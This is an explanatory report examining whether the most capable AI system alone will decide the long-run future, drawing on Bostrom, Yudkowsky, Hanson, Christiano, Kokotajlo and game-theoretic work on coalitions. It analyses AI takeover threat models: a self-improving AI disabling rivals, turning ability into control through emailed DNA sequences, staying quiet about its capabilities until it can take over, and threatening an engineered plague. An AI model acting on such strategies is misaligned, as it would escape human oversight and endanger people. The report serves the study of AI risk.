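# Whether long-run outcomes depend only on the leading AI system

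## The question and the ideas it rests on

At any given time, one artificial intelligence (AI) system is the most capable, and many weaker ones run alongside it. Much of the thinking about the long-term effects of AI assumes that the strongest system, or whoever controls it, will determine how the future goes. An analysis that starts from this assumption can leave out the weaker systems, the companies and countries that trail the leader, and most of humanity. This report calls this position the leader-only view.

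Its best-known source is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* is about AI far beyond human ability. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom's argument, reconstructs it as a chain of propositions. The first, which is close to the leader-only view, is that a system that is intelligent enough, relative to other intelligent systems, "will determine the fate of the world and universe". Bostrom counts humans, governments, emulated brains and computers as intelligent systems. The claim is therefore about the gap between the leader and everything that might oppose it, and no absolute level of ability would be enough on its own.

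The leader-only view is attractive as a working assumption because it simplifies strategy. If it holds, the main questions are who builds the first dominant system and whether that system is aligned, meaning that it pursues the aims its makers intended. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out in *The polarity problem* that if a single superintelligence defeats all others, the chance of a safe outcome is roughly the chance that this one system is aligned. With many superintelligences, the outcome also depends on what share of them is aligned, whether they fight, and whether people can find allies among them. The view also simplifies priorities, because it implies that work on a system that will never lead is mostly wasted.

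People who expect opposite endings can share the view. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sorted expert statements into camps. Under their "dominance doctrine", the first actor to build superintelligence keeps control of it and gains overwhelming power over everyone else. Under the "extinction doctrine", the system escapes control and humanity dies out or loses power for good. The two camps largely agree about how fast and how far AI will advance, and they part over whether the operators can keep hold of what they have built. (The extinction camp doesn't always need a single leader, though. Some of its members expect people to cede control gradually to many AI systems across the economy and politics.)

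### Three conditions

The leader-only view is correct only if a large gap opens between the leader and its followers, the leader can turn that gap into control, and that control lasts. The last condition matters because a century of dominance followed by a return to rivalry would not determine the long-run future.

Amadori and colleagues found much the same steps among proponents of the dominance doctrine: automated AI research yields an insurmountable lead, the lead yields overwhelming military superiority, and the winner uses that superiority to stop all other AI programmes. As an illustration, someone who gave each step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole view about a 34% chance, so a person can find every step likely and still doubt the conclusion.

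The usual reason to expect a large gap is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the possibility that progress is fairly continuous, with no single step big enough to be decisive. It also points out that a well-resourced state could catch up by stealing a model's weights (the trained parameters that make it work), provided it had the skill to run and improve the model. Even without theft, the gap could narrow through diffusion, the spread of a technology from leader to followers. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, note that if AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage.

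Bostrom calls the second condition a decisive strategic advantage. In *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz quotes the definition from the 2014 book, which requires a lead in technology and in other respects big enough "to achieve complete world domination". The lead required depends on the circumstances. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may be much harder than destruction. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) uses a stricter definition, under which the leader must have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents.

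Katzke and Futerman set a minimum for how far ahead a leader would have to be. Against a nuclear power, the leader's AI would have to undermine that country's ability to threaten retaliation. Mateusz argues that being much more powerful often doesn't bring control. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and did not get the regimes it wanted. The people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, have stone-age technology and have still turned away every attempt at contact.

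The island is a weak example because industrial countries have little to gain there, as Mateusz concedes. A larger problem is that the countries in these cases had some moral qualms about what it would take to win, which a misaligned AI might not have. Mateusz accepts that an AI could be able to take over or wreck civilisation without being useful to a government that wants to impose its values without unacceptable consequences. So the objection weakens the hope that a country will win a race more than it weakens the fear that an AI will.

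Economic size is another way to judge the distance. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading-group post on Bostrom's book, participants considered a team with a billion-dollar budget that suddenly becomes more productive. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that a 10,000-fold increase would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought others were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to start seizing theirs. But he thought a firm could gain a decisive advantage if the value of resources shifted abruptly. For example, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might find itself with 90% if AI research capacity suddenly became most of what mattered. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast change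 in capability would probably be decisive, especially if it took the world by surprise. Without such fast change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

The third condition has the least support. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, thought that permanent control was possible if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies allowed the ruling agency to block internal challenges. *Paths to singleton*, a conceptual essay, calls such an arrangement "overwhelmingly likely to be a stable outcome" once it exists. These are plausibility arguments, and the essay says explicitly that it is not an empirical investigation. But Bostrom also noted that wider use of cryptography might make some kinds of centralised control harder to establish, and Amadori and colleagues think it unclear whether a state that won an AI race could remain internally stable.

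### Singletons, poles, niches and backups

A singleton, in Bostrom's sense, is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A single machine in charge of the world would qualify, but so would a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a moral code that spread everywhere and enforced itself. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton of some kind.

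This breadth matters because a singleton could form in ways that make the leader-only view false. If many countries negotiated a world government, the long-run future would depend on all of them. Bostrom (2017) writes in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that a singleton is compatible with many people shaping the future together, and also with a small group capturing it.

A world is unipolar when one actor holds decisive power and multipolar when several do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the words for the number of superintelligences that shape the future, and they offer a simple model of which outcome to expect. The first powerful AI starts to prepare an attack that would permanently disempower its rivals. The second arrives after some lag and starts to prepare a defence. Write *A* for the time an attack takes, *D* for the time a defence takes and *L* for the lag.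 The outcome is unipolar if

*A* < *L* + *D*.

The time each system needs to become capable of acting cancels out, because the model assumes it is the same for both. With an average lag of 60 units of time, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, a unipolar outcome is close to certain in the model. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and the same defence time, its probability falls to about 0.3%. Nobody knows the real values, but the model shows that the size of a lead means little unless it is compared with the time needed to use it. The first two conditions therefore can't be judged separately.

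Those behind the leader might still fill a niche or serve as a backup. A niche is a role or set of resources that lets a system persist even though another system is more capable overall. For example, a small, cheap model that sorts email on a phone might stay in use however good the best system becomes. A backup is a system, institution or group of people that can take over or correct course if the leading system fails.

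Bostrom's 2005 note lists what can limit the damage in a world of many states when one of them adopts a ruinous economic system. Other states may overtake it or intervene, some of its people can emigrate, and foreign technology and examples gradually reach it. He argues that a bad singleton would have none of these correctives.

Many AIs would not necessarily be good backups for one another. Bostrom's 2017 paper observes that AIs copied from the same template may all contain the same flaw, and that even a large number of AIs may not care about people. It notes that the existence of many competing modern humans did little to help the other hominid species that once shared the planet.

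### System, company or country

Writers on this subject shift between three meanings of "leader". The dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues describe it, starts with an "actor" that automates AI research and ends with a "leading superpower" that can neutralise its adversaries. Their quotations for the first step include one from a pitch deck in which the AI company Anthropic predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". That claim is about companies, and researchers can start to test it with measurements because those models now exist. Aschenbrenner, in *The free world must prevail*, makes the claim about countries, arguing that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage and that the contest is between the free world and China. Bostrom's original definition covered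 any agent that might hold the advantage, including an AI acting for itself.

For example, suppose company A leads company B by one month, both are in the same country, and the best company in a rival country is ten months behind A. The leading company then has a lead of one month, while the leading country has a lead of ten. The first condition might hold for the country but not for the company. If it does hold for the country, at least two companies and a government will have a say in what happens next, so the outcome won't depend simply on one leader and its values.

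It is also unclear what counts as one "system". Sotala (2016), in *AI risk model*, asks how to distinguish many AIs that share goals and information from one AI made of many parts, and concludes that the difference may be one of degree. For the leader-only view, a thousand cooperating copies under one owner should probably count as one system, but two copies with different owners and instructions are harder to classify.

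### Best-shot, summation and weakest-link

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes three rules for how individual contributions combine into the available amount of a public good, which everyone in a community shares. Under summation, the standard assumption at the time, the amount is the total of all contributions. Under a weakest-link rule, it is the smallest contribution, as with a chain in which each person is responsible for one link. Under a best-shot rule, it is the largest contribution.

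Take four AI developers whose contributions to some shared goal are 9, 5, 4 and 2.

| Rule | Outcome | If the top developer adds 1 | If the bottom developer adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-shot | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Summation | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| Weakest-link | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The search for a new drug is close to best-shot, because once one AI system finds a compound that works, the failures of the others hardly matter. Repairing flaws in widely used software is closer to summation, because each system's fixes add to the total, minus some overlap. Containment is a weakest-link problem. Sotala notes that even if no AI project is careless, more projects make it more likely that at least one project's containment fails. Bostrom's 2017 paper gives a similar example from biology, a destructive microorganism that is cheap to make and very expensive to defend against. With many independent actors, somebody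 would probably release it eventually.

The leader-only view treats the long-run future as a variant of Hirshleifer's best-shot case, in which a community gets the best contribution any member offers. On the leader-only view, the community instead gets the values of the most capable system, even if those values are the worst available and the second most capable system is well aligned.

Hirshleifer wrote that best-shot situations tend to arise when there is "a single prize of overwhelming importance", which is more or less how advocates of an AI race describe superintelligence. But the rule can differ from one part of a problem to another. Sandler (2006) applied Hirshleifer's idea to alliances, counter-terrorism and the spread of weapons, and found that different rules could have profoundly different policy implications. Two rules can also apply within one contest. *The Attack-and-Defense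 Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) models a fight in which the attackers' success depends on their best member and the defenders' on their weakest.

A leader that met all three conditions could override these differences. It could stop the careless project or the release of the microorganism, and solving the weakest-link problem would then depend on the leader alone. Until a leader meets those conditions, weaker actors can still spoil outcomes and sometimes improve them.

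### What each kind of evidence can show

The most direct evidence about the gap comes from giving leading and trailing systems the same tasks and estimating how many months separate them. But a lead measured today is weak evidence about a feedback loop that has not started. Researchers can also use economic models to work out what would make a lead grow or shrink, given assumptions about copying and the returns to research.

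Control is harder to study before anyone has it. Researchers can use game theory to work out when a weaker party keeps bargaining power, but they have to specify the pay-offs. Experiments that mix strong and weak AI agents can show whether the weak ones change what the group does, though little is usually at stake. War games and scenarios can reveal moves that a formal model leaves out, and forecasts record what informed people expect.

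Past technological leads, some of which lasted and some of which faded, provide evidence on whether control lasts, but none was held by a machine that could improve itself. Ecological models can show when weaker populations survive alongside a stronger one, though a species does not plan to eliminate its competitors and an AI might. Research on reliability and diversity can help assess whether additional systems would serve as backups by catching the leader's mistakes or would repeat them. Informal argument can establish what would have to be true for each of the three conditions to hold, but usually not whether those things are true.

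## Arguments that the first system to pull ahead decides the outcome

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Yudkowsky tried to work out how large such an explosion might be, and Bostrom used similar reasoning in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014).

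According to this argument, an AI that improves itself turns a small lead into a very large one and uses it to disable or absorb its rivals. Nobody can then oppose its aims, so those aims determine the long-run outcome. Most of the dispute has been about the first step, whether a small lead would grow that much.

### How a small lead could become a large one

Yudkowsky's central quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra intelligence an AI gains by using the intelligence it already has to improve itself. He illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if *k* is below one and grows if it is above one. The Chicago reactor had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. This pace was manageable because a small share of the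 neutrons arrived late. If they had all arrived promptly, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k*. The delay in each cycle can therefore affect the speed of growth as much as the return does.

Yudkowsky describes three cases for AI. If *k* is well below one, the result is a "fizzle", because each gain in performance requires exponentially more computing power. Millions of copies of a genius would then achieve only slightly more than one copy. If *k* is slightly above one, the result is "combustion", in which AI gradually speeds up the world economy and no single system contributes more than a tiny part of the progress. If *k* is far above one, the result is an "explosion", in which an AI rewrites its own software or gets more hardware, and improves in short cycles without waiting for anyone to build a new chip factory.

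Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion, and his main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so the returns to improving brains do not seem to have fallen sharply. People have also never been able to use the gains from farming, science or computers to give themselves larger or faster brains, as an AI could. This evidence is fairly indirect, and Yudkowsky accepts that engineers might find the last steps harder than evolution did, although he would be astonished if they did.

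In his most extreme scenario, the nearest competitor is only seven days behind. The leader's ability rises so steeply towards the end that the leader can shut down or restrict any rival within those seven days. Bostrom starts from longer leads. According to Katja Grace's summary of his chapter, leading projects in the past have been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. He argues that a second project could begin its takeoff before the first finished and still be far less capable when the first reached superintelligence.

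### The lead compared with the doubling time

Whether three months is a long lead depends on how fast ability is growing. For the leader to get out of reach, the time AI takes to double its ability must be much shorter than the lead. If leader and follower move along the same exponential path, with a lead of *L* and a doubling time of *T*, the leader's advantage is

2^(*L*/*T*).

If ability doubles every month, a leader with a three-month lead is three doublings ahead and has eight times the follower's ability. If ability doubles every six months, the same lead is half a doubling, and the leader has about 1.4 times the follower's ability.

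If the lead stays at three months, exponential growth keeps this ratio constant, because three months always contain the same number of doublings. The absolute gap keeps growing, but if abilities simply add up, eight followers could together match an eightfold leader in ten years, just as they could today.

The ratio widens if growth is faster than exponential, because the doubling time itself shrinks. Suppose the first doubling takes six months, the second takes three, the third takes one and a half, and so on. A follower on the same path, three months behind, would fall back like this:

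| Month | Leader's ability | Follower's ability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 10.5 | 8 | 2.7 | 3 |
| 11.25 | 16 | 3.2 | 5 |

The lead is three months in every row. Mathematicians call this kind of growth hyperbolic, and in theory it reaches infinity at month 12. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) observes that real systems run into frictions long before that and their growth slows into an S-curve, but nobody knows at what point AI's growth would slow. If both systems eventually flatten out at the same level, the follower catches up, so the leader has to use its advantage before then.

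Slower growth instead shrinks the leader's relative advantage. If ability rises by the same amount every month, starting from zero, a follower three months behind has half the leader's ability at month six and three-quarters of it at month twelve.

Current estimates give rough values for the formula. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply annual gains of 1.5-fold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from investment and 3-fold from algorithms, then round down. Tenfold growth a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, so a three-month lead means about 1.8 times as much effective compute. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tracks another measure, the length of task that AI can reliably complete on its own. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives a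 doubling time of about four months for this measure, down from seven, so a three-month lead means tasks about 1.7 times as long.

These ratios are much smaller than the argument requires. Christiano considered a 10,000-fold jump in productivity, which is about 13 doublings. To fit them into a three-month lead, the doubling time would have to be roughly one week, so the argument depends on the doubling time falling far below its present value. This comparison is crude, since an AI that can do tasks twice as long is not twice as powerful in any general sense.

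Training time might keep the first system to pull ahead from deciding the outcome, but it is a weaker limit than it looks. If each new model takes three months to train, a project with a three-month lead completes only one training cycle before its follower reaches the leader's starting point. However, the software around a model improves faster than that, and a future AI might learn new methods without retraining.

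Returns to research might also diminish. Genewein and colleagues note that if each further step in capability requires exponentially more effective compute, even exponential growth in compute gives only linear progress. In that case the leader's relative advantage would shrink.

Hardware may be the firmest limit on how fast AI can improve, because chip factories and power stations take years to build. The Decoder reports that in a scenario of full recursive self-improvement described by Anthropic, only compute limits the pace. In that scenario, a project with better algorithms could still lose to one with more chips. Yudkowsky responds that an AI could buy or steal access to existing hardware. That would give it a large jump, but only once.

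### How much AI research AI now does

If AI is starting to speed up its own development, the first signs should appear inside the companies that build it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that the company's AI, Claude, led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work. The exact share is uncertain because the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, but those ratings would have to be badly wrong to account for a rise of that size in six months.

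Narrower measures also show improvement. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the CORE-Bench test, in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had more or less mastered the test fifteen months later.

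Claude can do a large share of the work without making research much faster. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the other 74% at their old pace, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. This probably understates the effect, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, and cheap AI labour allows projects that nobody would otherwise have started. But research also needs computing power for experiments, which faster workers don't supply.

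Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disagree about how much labour would have to speed up to double the overall pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that it would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood rejects that estimate in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It guesses that speeding up labour about fivefold would be enough, and it reads a model by the forecasters at the AI Futures Project as implying about eightfold. A real fourfold gain would bring Anthropic close to doubling its rate of progress on Redwood's figure, but would leave it far short on Anthropic's own. Until this is resolved, the 26% is evidence that AI is taking over the work, but very little evidence of how short the doubling time will become.

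Capability scores have also been rising faster, but self-improvement may have little to do with it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The change came in April 2024, long before Claude led much research and roughly when models trained to reason at length before answering first appeared.

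One company's figures also can't show on their own whether its lead is growing. If all the leading companies automate their research at a similar rate, the doubling time shortens for all of them. A lead of a given number of months would then represent more progress, but the lead would not necessarily get longer.

### Hanson's case that progress would be shared

The economist Robin Hanson has long disputed Yudkowsky's view that one AI project will pull ahead of the others. They debated the question in blog posts in late 2008 and in person in 2011. One of their main disagreements was whether an intelligence explosion would happen inside one project or across the whole economy.

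Yudkowsky acknowledges a difficulty for his own side. If knowledge compounds, the country with the most knowledge should be pulling further ahead, and it isn't. When he wrote, China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, because China could cheaply import knowledge that others had already produced. Early humans, however, did leave chimpanzees behind, because human genetic improvements never reached the chimpanzee gene pool. Much of the debate therefore depends on whether AI projects are more like countries or species.

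In the scenario closest to Hanson's view, AI projects are like countries. Their systems become similar enough to trade code and improvements, and each project gets most of its progress from the rest of the world. An innovation earns more if its owner sells it to everyone, just as a novelist earns more by selling a book than by keeping the only copy. Hanson also doubted that a single insight could put one project far ahead. Katja Grace quotes him on his nine years as an AI researcher: "I never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference".

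Yudkowsky replied that selling a discovery stops making sense if it is powerful enough and quick enough to use, and that an AI with its own aims would gain more by keeping quiet until it had taken over. He also thought AI designs were too varied for much trade between AIs. But open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared algorithms, and he wrote that this and Hanson's argument had shifted him significantly towards taking the shared scenario seriously.

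Progress since then looks more like Hanson's picture. Nearly all leading models use variants of one design, the transformer, so an idea that works in one project will often work in another. Genewein and colleagues report that gains in algorithmic efficiency have come largely from many small changes, with only a few breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer. But the leading companies now keep many of their methods secret, as Yudkowsky's scenario requires. And the debate was about AI that does most of its own research, so progress made mainly by people can't settle it.

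Hanson's scenario might not be good for people either. Yudkowsky points out that nobody can install a new cognitive algorithm in a human brain, so people could be left out of a boom shared among machines. If so, the leader-only view would be wrong about the other AI systems, but it would still be roughly correct to leave most of humanity out of the model.

### Whether a slow takeoff could have the same result

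In the guest section he wrote for Katja Grace's post, Christiano objects that a small group with better technology will still do research more slowly than everyone else put together, unless its advantage is enormous. He adds that the group will normally sell or lease its technology, because the technology is worth more when more people use it. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepts Christiano's forecast of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argues that even then there is at least a 30% chance that one project will be able to take over the world if it chooses.

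He begins with military power, claiming that on several occasions in the last 300 years the strongest state could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier. No state ever got 30 years ahead of its contemporaries. But if everything moves 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of progress takes between about four months and three years, and a lead of that length is conceivable.

Kokotajlo then describes a simple model of how such a lead could arise. Each project produces innovations, chooses whether to publish them or keep them secret, and can use its own secrets plus everything public. Suppose the leader makes 12 innovations a year and ten followers make 10 each. If nobody publishes, the leader has 60 after five years. Each follower needs a sixth year to reach 60, so the leader is a year ahead, although the followers together have produced more than eight times as many innovations. If every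 project publishes half of its innovations, the lead after five years is only about one month. In this model, a project can lead while producing far less than its rivals combined, but the lead is large only if secrecy is widespread.

Kokotajlo thinks a leading project could keep its secrets long enough to stay ahead, because leaks and spying depend on people and would not speed up 10 to 100 times along with research. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. The leader also would not have to sell its best technology to survive, since investors have supported loss-making AI companies for years.

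The weakness in Kokotajlo's argument is that followers would also have AI, and could use it to copy the leader's products or work out its methods. The argument is much stronger for a project whose AI is far more capable than any other than for one of several at a similar level. His illustration also miscalculates in equating a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. At 10 to 100 times the pace of the Industrial Revolution, six months is equivalent to 5 to 50 years, so a six-month lead reaches his 30-year threshold only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

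One objection is that the followers would unite. He replies that AI research is harder to pool than trade because it depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition would just be another project. He seems to concede a lot here, because if a coalition of trailing projects can become the leader, the outcome depends on who joins it.

### From ability to control

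Yudkowsky sketches one way an AI might turn ability into power. The AI learns to predict how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that synthesise proteins to order, and uses the results to build molecular machinery. In a sense, the first step has already happened. In 2020 the AI system AlphaFold largely solved the prediction of protein structures, and laboratories worldwide now use it, but it has given no one a decisive advantage. AlphaFold is a specialised tool that doesn't make plans, so this doesn't refute the scenario, but it does suggest that most of the difficulty lies in the remaining steps.

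*Superintelligence 8*, a later post in the same reading group, reports a more general form of this objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. He criticised Bostrom for assuming that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Routes to power also take different amounts of time, and an AI with a lead of a few months could use only the fast ones. It might sabotage a rival's computers within days if their defences were poor, but winning elections or buying up an industry would probably take years.

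Absorbing rivals through trade is one of the slow routes, and it may not concentrate control. Katja Grace notes that one company's AI could become more capable than the rest of humanity combined without gaining a decisive advantage, because its copies would be working for many different customers. Bostrom expected that states which saw an intelligence explosion coming might take over the leading project, in which case the aims that prevailed might not be its builders'.

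A leader might also choose not to use its advantage. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use a decisive advantage to form a singleton. One reader in the discussion under Katja Grace's post attributed this partly to human risk aversion. The United States of 1945 would probably have refused a gamble with even odds of world supremacy or destruction, whereas an AI whose goals extended across the galaxy might accept it. So an AI acting on its own aims is more likely to turn an advantage into control than a company or country using one.

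### Which aims would govern, and for how long

If a leading AI does win control, Yudkowsky argues that giving it a nearly correct copy of human values would be worth very little because those values are so complex, just as a phone number with one wrong digit doesn't reach the right person. He also expects careful projects to be slower, because they would delay self-improvements until they could show that the AI's goals would survive them. In a close race, this favours developers who skip that work.

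*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the fullest argument that such control could last. Past regimes have ended because rulers died, successors had other ideas, officials and soldiers defected, or outsiders invaded. The paper argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work, could remove most of these causes. An institution could store a detailed record of its founding values digitally, with many copies and error correction, so that the record would almost never degrade. It could staff itself with AI systems that don't age, check them against stored originals, and replace any whose values had drifted. In a new situation, it could run a copy of an original system and ask it what the founders' values implied. The paper concludes that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions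 of years, and plausibly for trillions.

This is a much better case for the third condition, that control lasts, than the plausibility arguments in the earlier singleton literature, because it goes through the known causes of collapse and proposes a remedy for each. But it is an argument about technical feasibility. It assumes that someone can reliably give AI systems the intended values, which nobody yet knows how to do, and that no outside power is strong enough to interfere. A single victorious leader could meet the second assumption, but the three authors also consider a large majority of the world's economic and military powers setting up the institution together. It would then preserve the values those powers had agreed on.

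## Game theory on whether weaker parties keep influence

The most capable AI system might start with only a small share of the world's money, computers and territory. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help work out how much influence over the future everyone else would keep.

### Copying the leader's strategy

Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, imagines that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. The humans divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. Every group copies whatever the AI does to gain influence, such as buying chip factories. Because all 100 players are the same size and follow the same strategy, each can expect a hundredth of the long-run influence, and humans keep about 99% of it.

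"Stealing" here only means copying. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an equivalent strategy that would gain the group a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its owners can decide later what to do with it, as with money or computing power. Christiano includes this condition because people don't yet know what they want in the long run.

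The argument comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a unit-sum game, the players' actions determine how a fixed total of 1 is divided among them. The game is symmetric if swapping two players' actions also swaps their shares. Taylor proved that in a symmetric unit-sum game, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number above 1, can secure an expected share of at least (*k* − 1)/*k* if it knows its opponents' strategy. The coalition forms *k* − 1 groups, each as large as the opposing side, and each group independently copies that side's strategy. By symmetry, the opponents' expected share can't exceed that of any one group. With *k* = 100, this gives Christiano's 99%.

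The guarantee is weaker for smaller majorities. A coalition with 66% of the players faces opponents with 34%, so it has room for only one full copy of them, and the theorem guarantees it only half of the total. A reader of Taylor's post pointed out that this limit is real, because in some symmetric games a coalition of almost two-thirds can't get more than half.

A minority has no guaranteed share. Suppose every player picks a number from 1 to 1,000, and only those who picked the most popular number receive a share. A coalition of 51% can secretly choose a random number and have all its members pick it. Each outsider has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing the number, so the other 49% together can expect at most 0.1% of the total.

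Symmetry is a very strong assumption because it rules out most of what makes a leader dangerous. All players have the same options and act at the same moment, so none can be cleverer than the others or move first. Taylor also notes that the best way to gain resources depends on a player's circumstances, and that it isn't obvious how to adapt another player's plan to different ones. So the result supports the claim that influence will depend more on resources than on rank if most people have AI about as good as the best unaligned AI.

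### Where copying fails

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and he considers unsolved alignment the most important. If every sufficiently smart AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips, building one is a good strategy only for someone who wants paperclips. One commenter doubted that the 99% case would arise in that situation. If developers deployed their systems without solving alignment, unaligned AIs would probably end up with most of the resources.

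Other failures could occur even with aligned AI, because some parties can make threats that others can't match. An AI that cares only about paperclips can threaten to release an engineered plague, and humans can't make an equivalent threat because the AI doesn't get ill. A group with 1% of the world's resources might threaten to destroy everything unless it receives half, and a majority that wants the world to survive can't credibly make the same threat. Such threats can give a weak party far more influence than its resources would suggest. Christiano had no strong view on how serious this problem is, but said it could be a big deal.

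People also want things other than influence over the distant future. If the AI invests all of its 1% in long-run influence while humans invest a tenth of their 99%, the AI's share of the total investment is about 9%. Christiano sees this as a one-time advantage that a majority could partly reverse, for example by taxing savings.

Acting together may be harder for people than for AIs. Christiano suggests that AIs with explicit goals could negotiate a precise compromise, while humans who don't yet know what they want would struggle to do the same. In *Synchronous vs. Asynchronous Coalitions in Multiplayer Games*, Buck, Babyak and colleagues (2024) show that even in simple symmetric games, such as a form of poker, a coalition with full communication can do better than one with partial communication. Taylor's copying strategy is fairly robust to this problem because each group needs only as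 much internal coordination as its opponent has, but it can't give humans the extra efficiency of a large, united coalition.

In the comments, the researcher Wei Dai argued that even an aligned AI could be at a competitive disadvantage. Christiano's approach to alignment relies on AI that respects its user's short-term preferences, including the preference to stay in control. Dai objected that people make strategic mistakes, and that an AI that respects those mistakes will compete badly against one that plans freely for the long term. People may also be unable to copy a subtle strategy because they don't understand it. Christiano replied that by a short-term preference he meant something like wanting to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", as the user would judge it on reflection. Dai answered that Christiano's earlier writing had described much narrower preferences,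 such as scheduling an appointment, and that he seemed to use the narrow meaning when arguing for safety and the broad one when arguing for competitiveness. Christiano accepted that he might have made this mistake, but said he would be surprised if it hid an important problem. They didn't settle how an AI could work out what its user would want on reflection while remaining under the control of the user as they are now.

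Christiano concluded that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to act on. 23 readers later estimated under the post how likely he is to be right, with a median of 28%. His conclusion seems too generous for a contest against a system that is far ahead, but he adds that a majority can stop a minority from doing something harmful without relying on copying.

### One system or many

Humans might hold much less than 99%. In their draft on the polarity problem, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new AI system has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one superintelligence defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large population of superintelligences survives, about 10% of them will advocate for humanity. They tentatively prefer the second case, partly because small states often gain influence by joining coalitions.

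If only the share of the universe put to good use matters, a 10% chance of everything has the same expected value as a guaranteed 10%. Having many AI systems is better than having one only if a small share secures something especially valuable, such as human survival. In Taylor's number game, a united 90% could take nearly everything, so a small share might not secure this.

But the other 90% might have little in common. Suppose two unaligned blocs each have 45% of the power and the aligned systems have 10%. Any two of the three form a majority, so both large blocs have reason to bid for the small one's support. If the split is instead 60%, 30% and 10%, the largest bloc already has a majority and doesn't need the others. A 10% share therefore protects people only if the stronger systems are divided so that its support can create a majority, and even then, fighting between them could kill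 people who have no part in it.

The thought experiment also treats alignment as independent across systems. If each system independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 65% with 10 systems and 99.5% with 50. But if all the developers use the same alignment method, and it has a 10% chance of working, then there is a 10% chance that every system is aligned and a 90% chance that none is, so adding systems doesn't improve the odds. Real systems share a lot of training data and techniques, so they probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

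The number of systems also affects whether the leader would attack in the first place. In an extended version of their model, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that an AI attacks if

*pW* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *N*,

where *p* is its estimate of the chance of success, and *W*, *F* and *N* are the values it places on winning, failing and not attacking. If these are 100, 0 and 50, it attacks when it thinks success is more likely than not. If retaliation lowers the value of failure to −200, it needs to be more than 83% sure.

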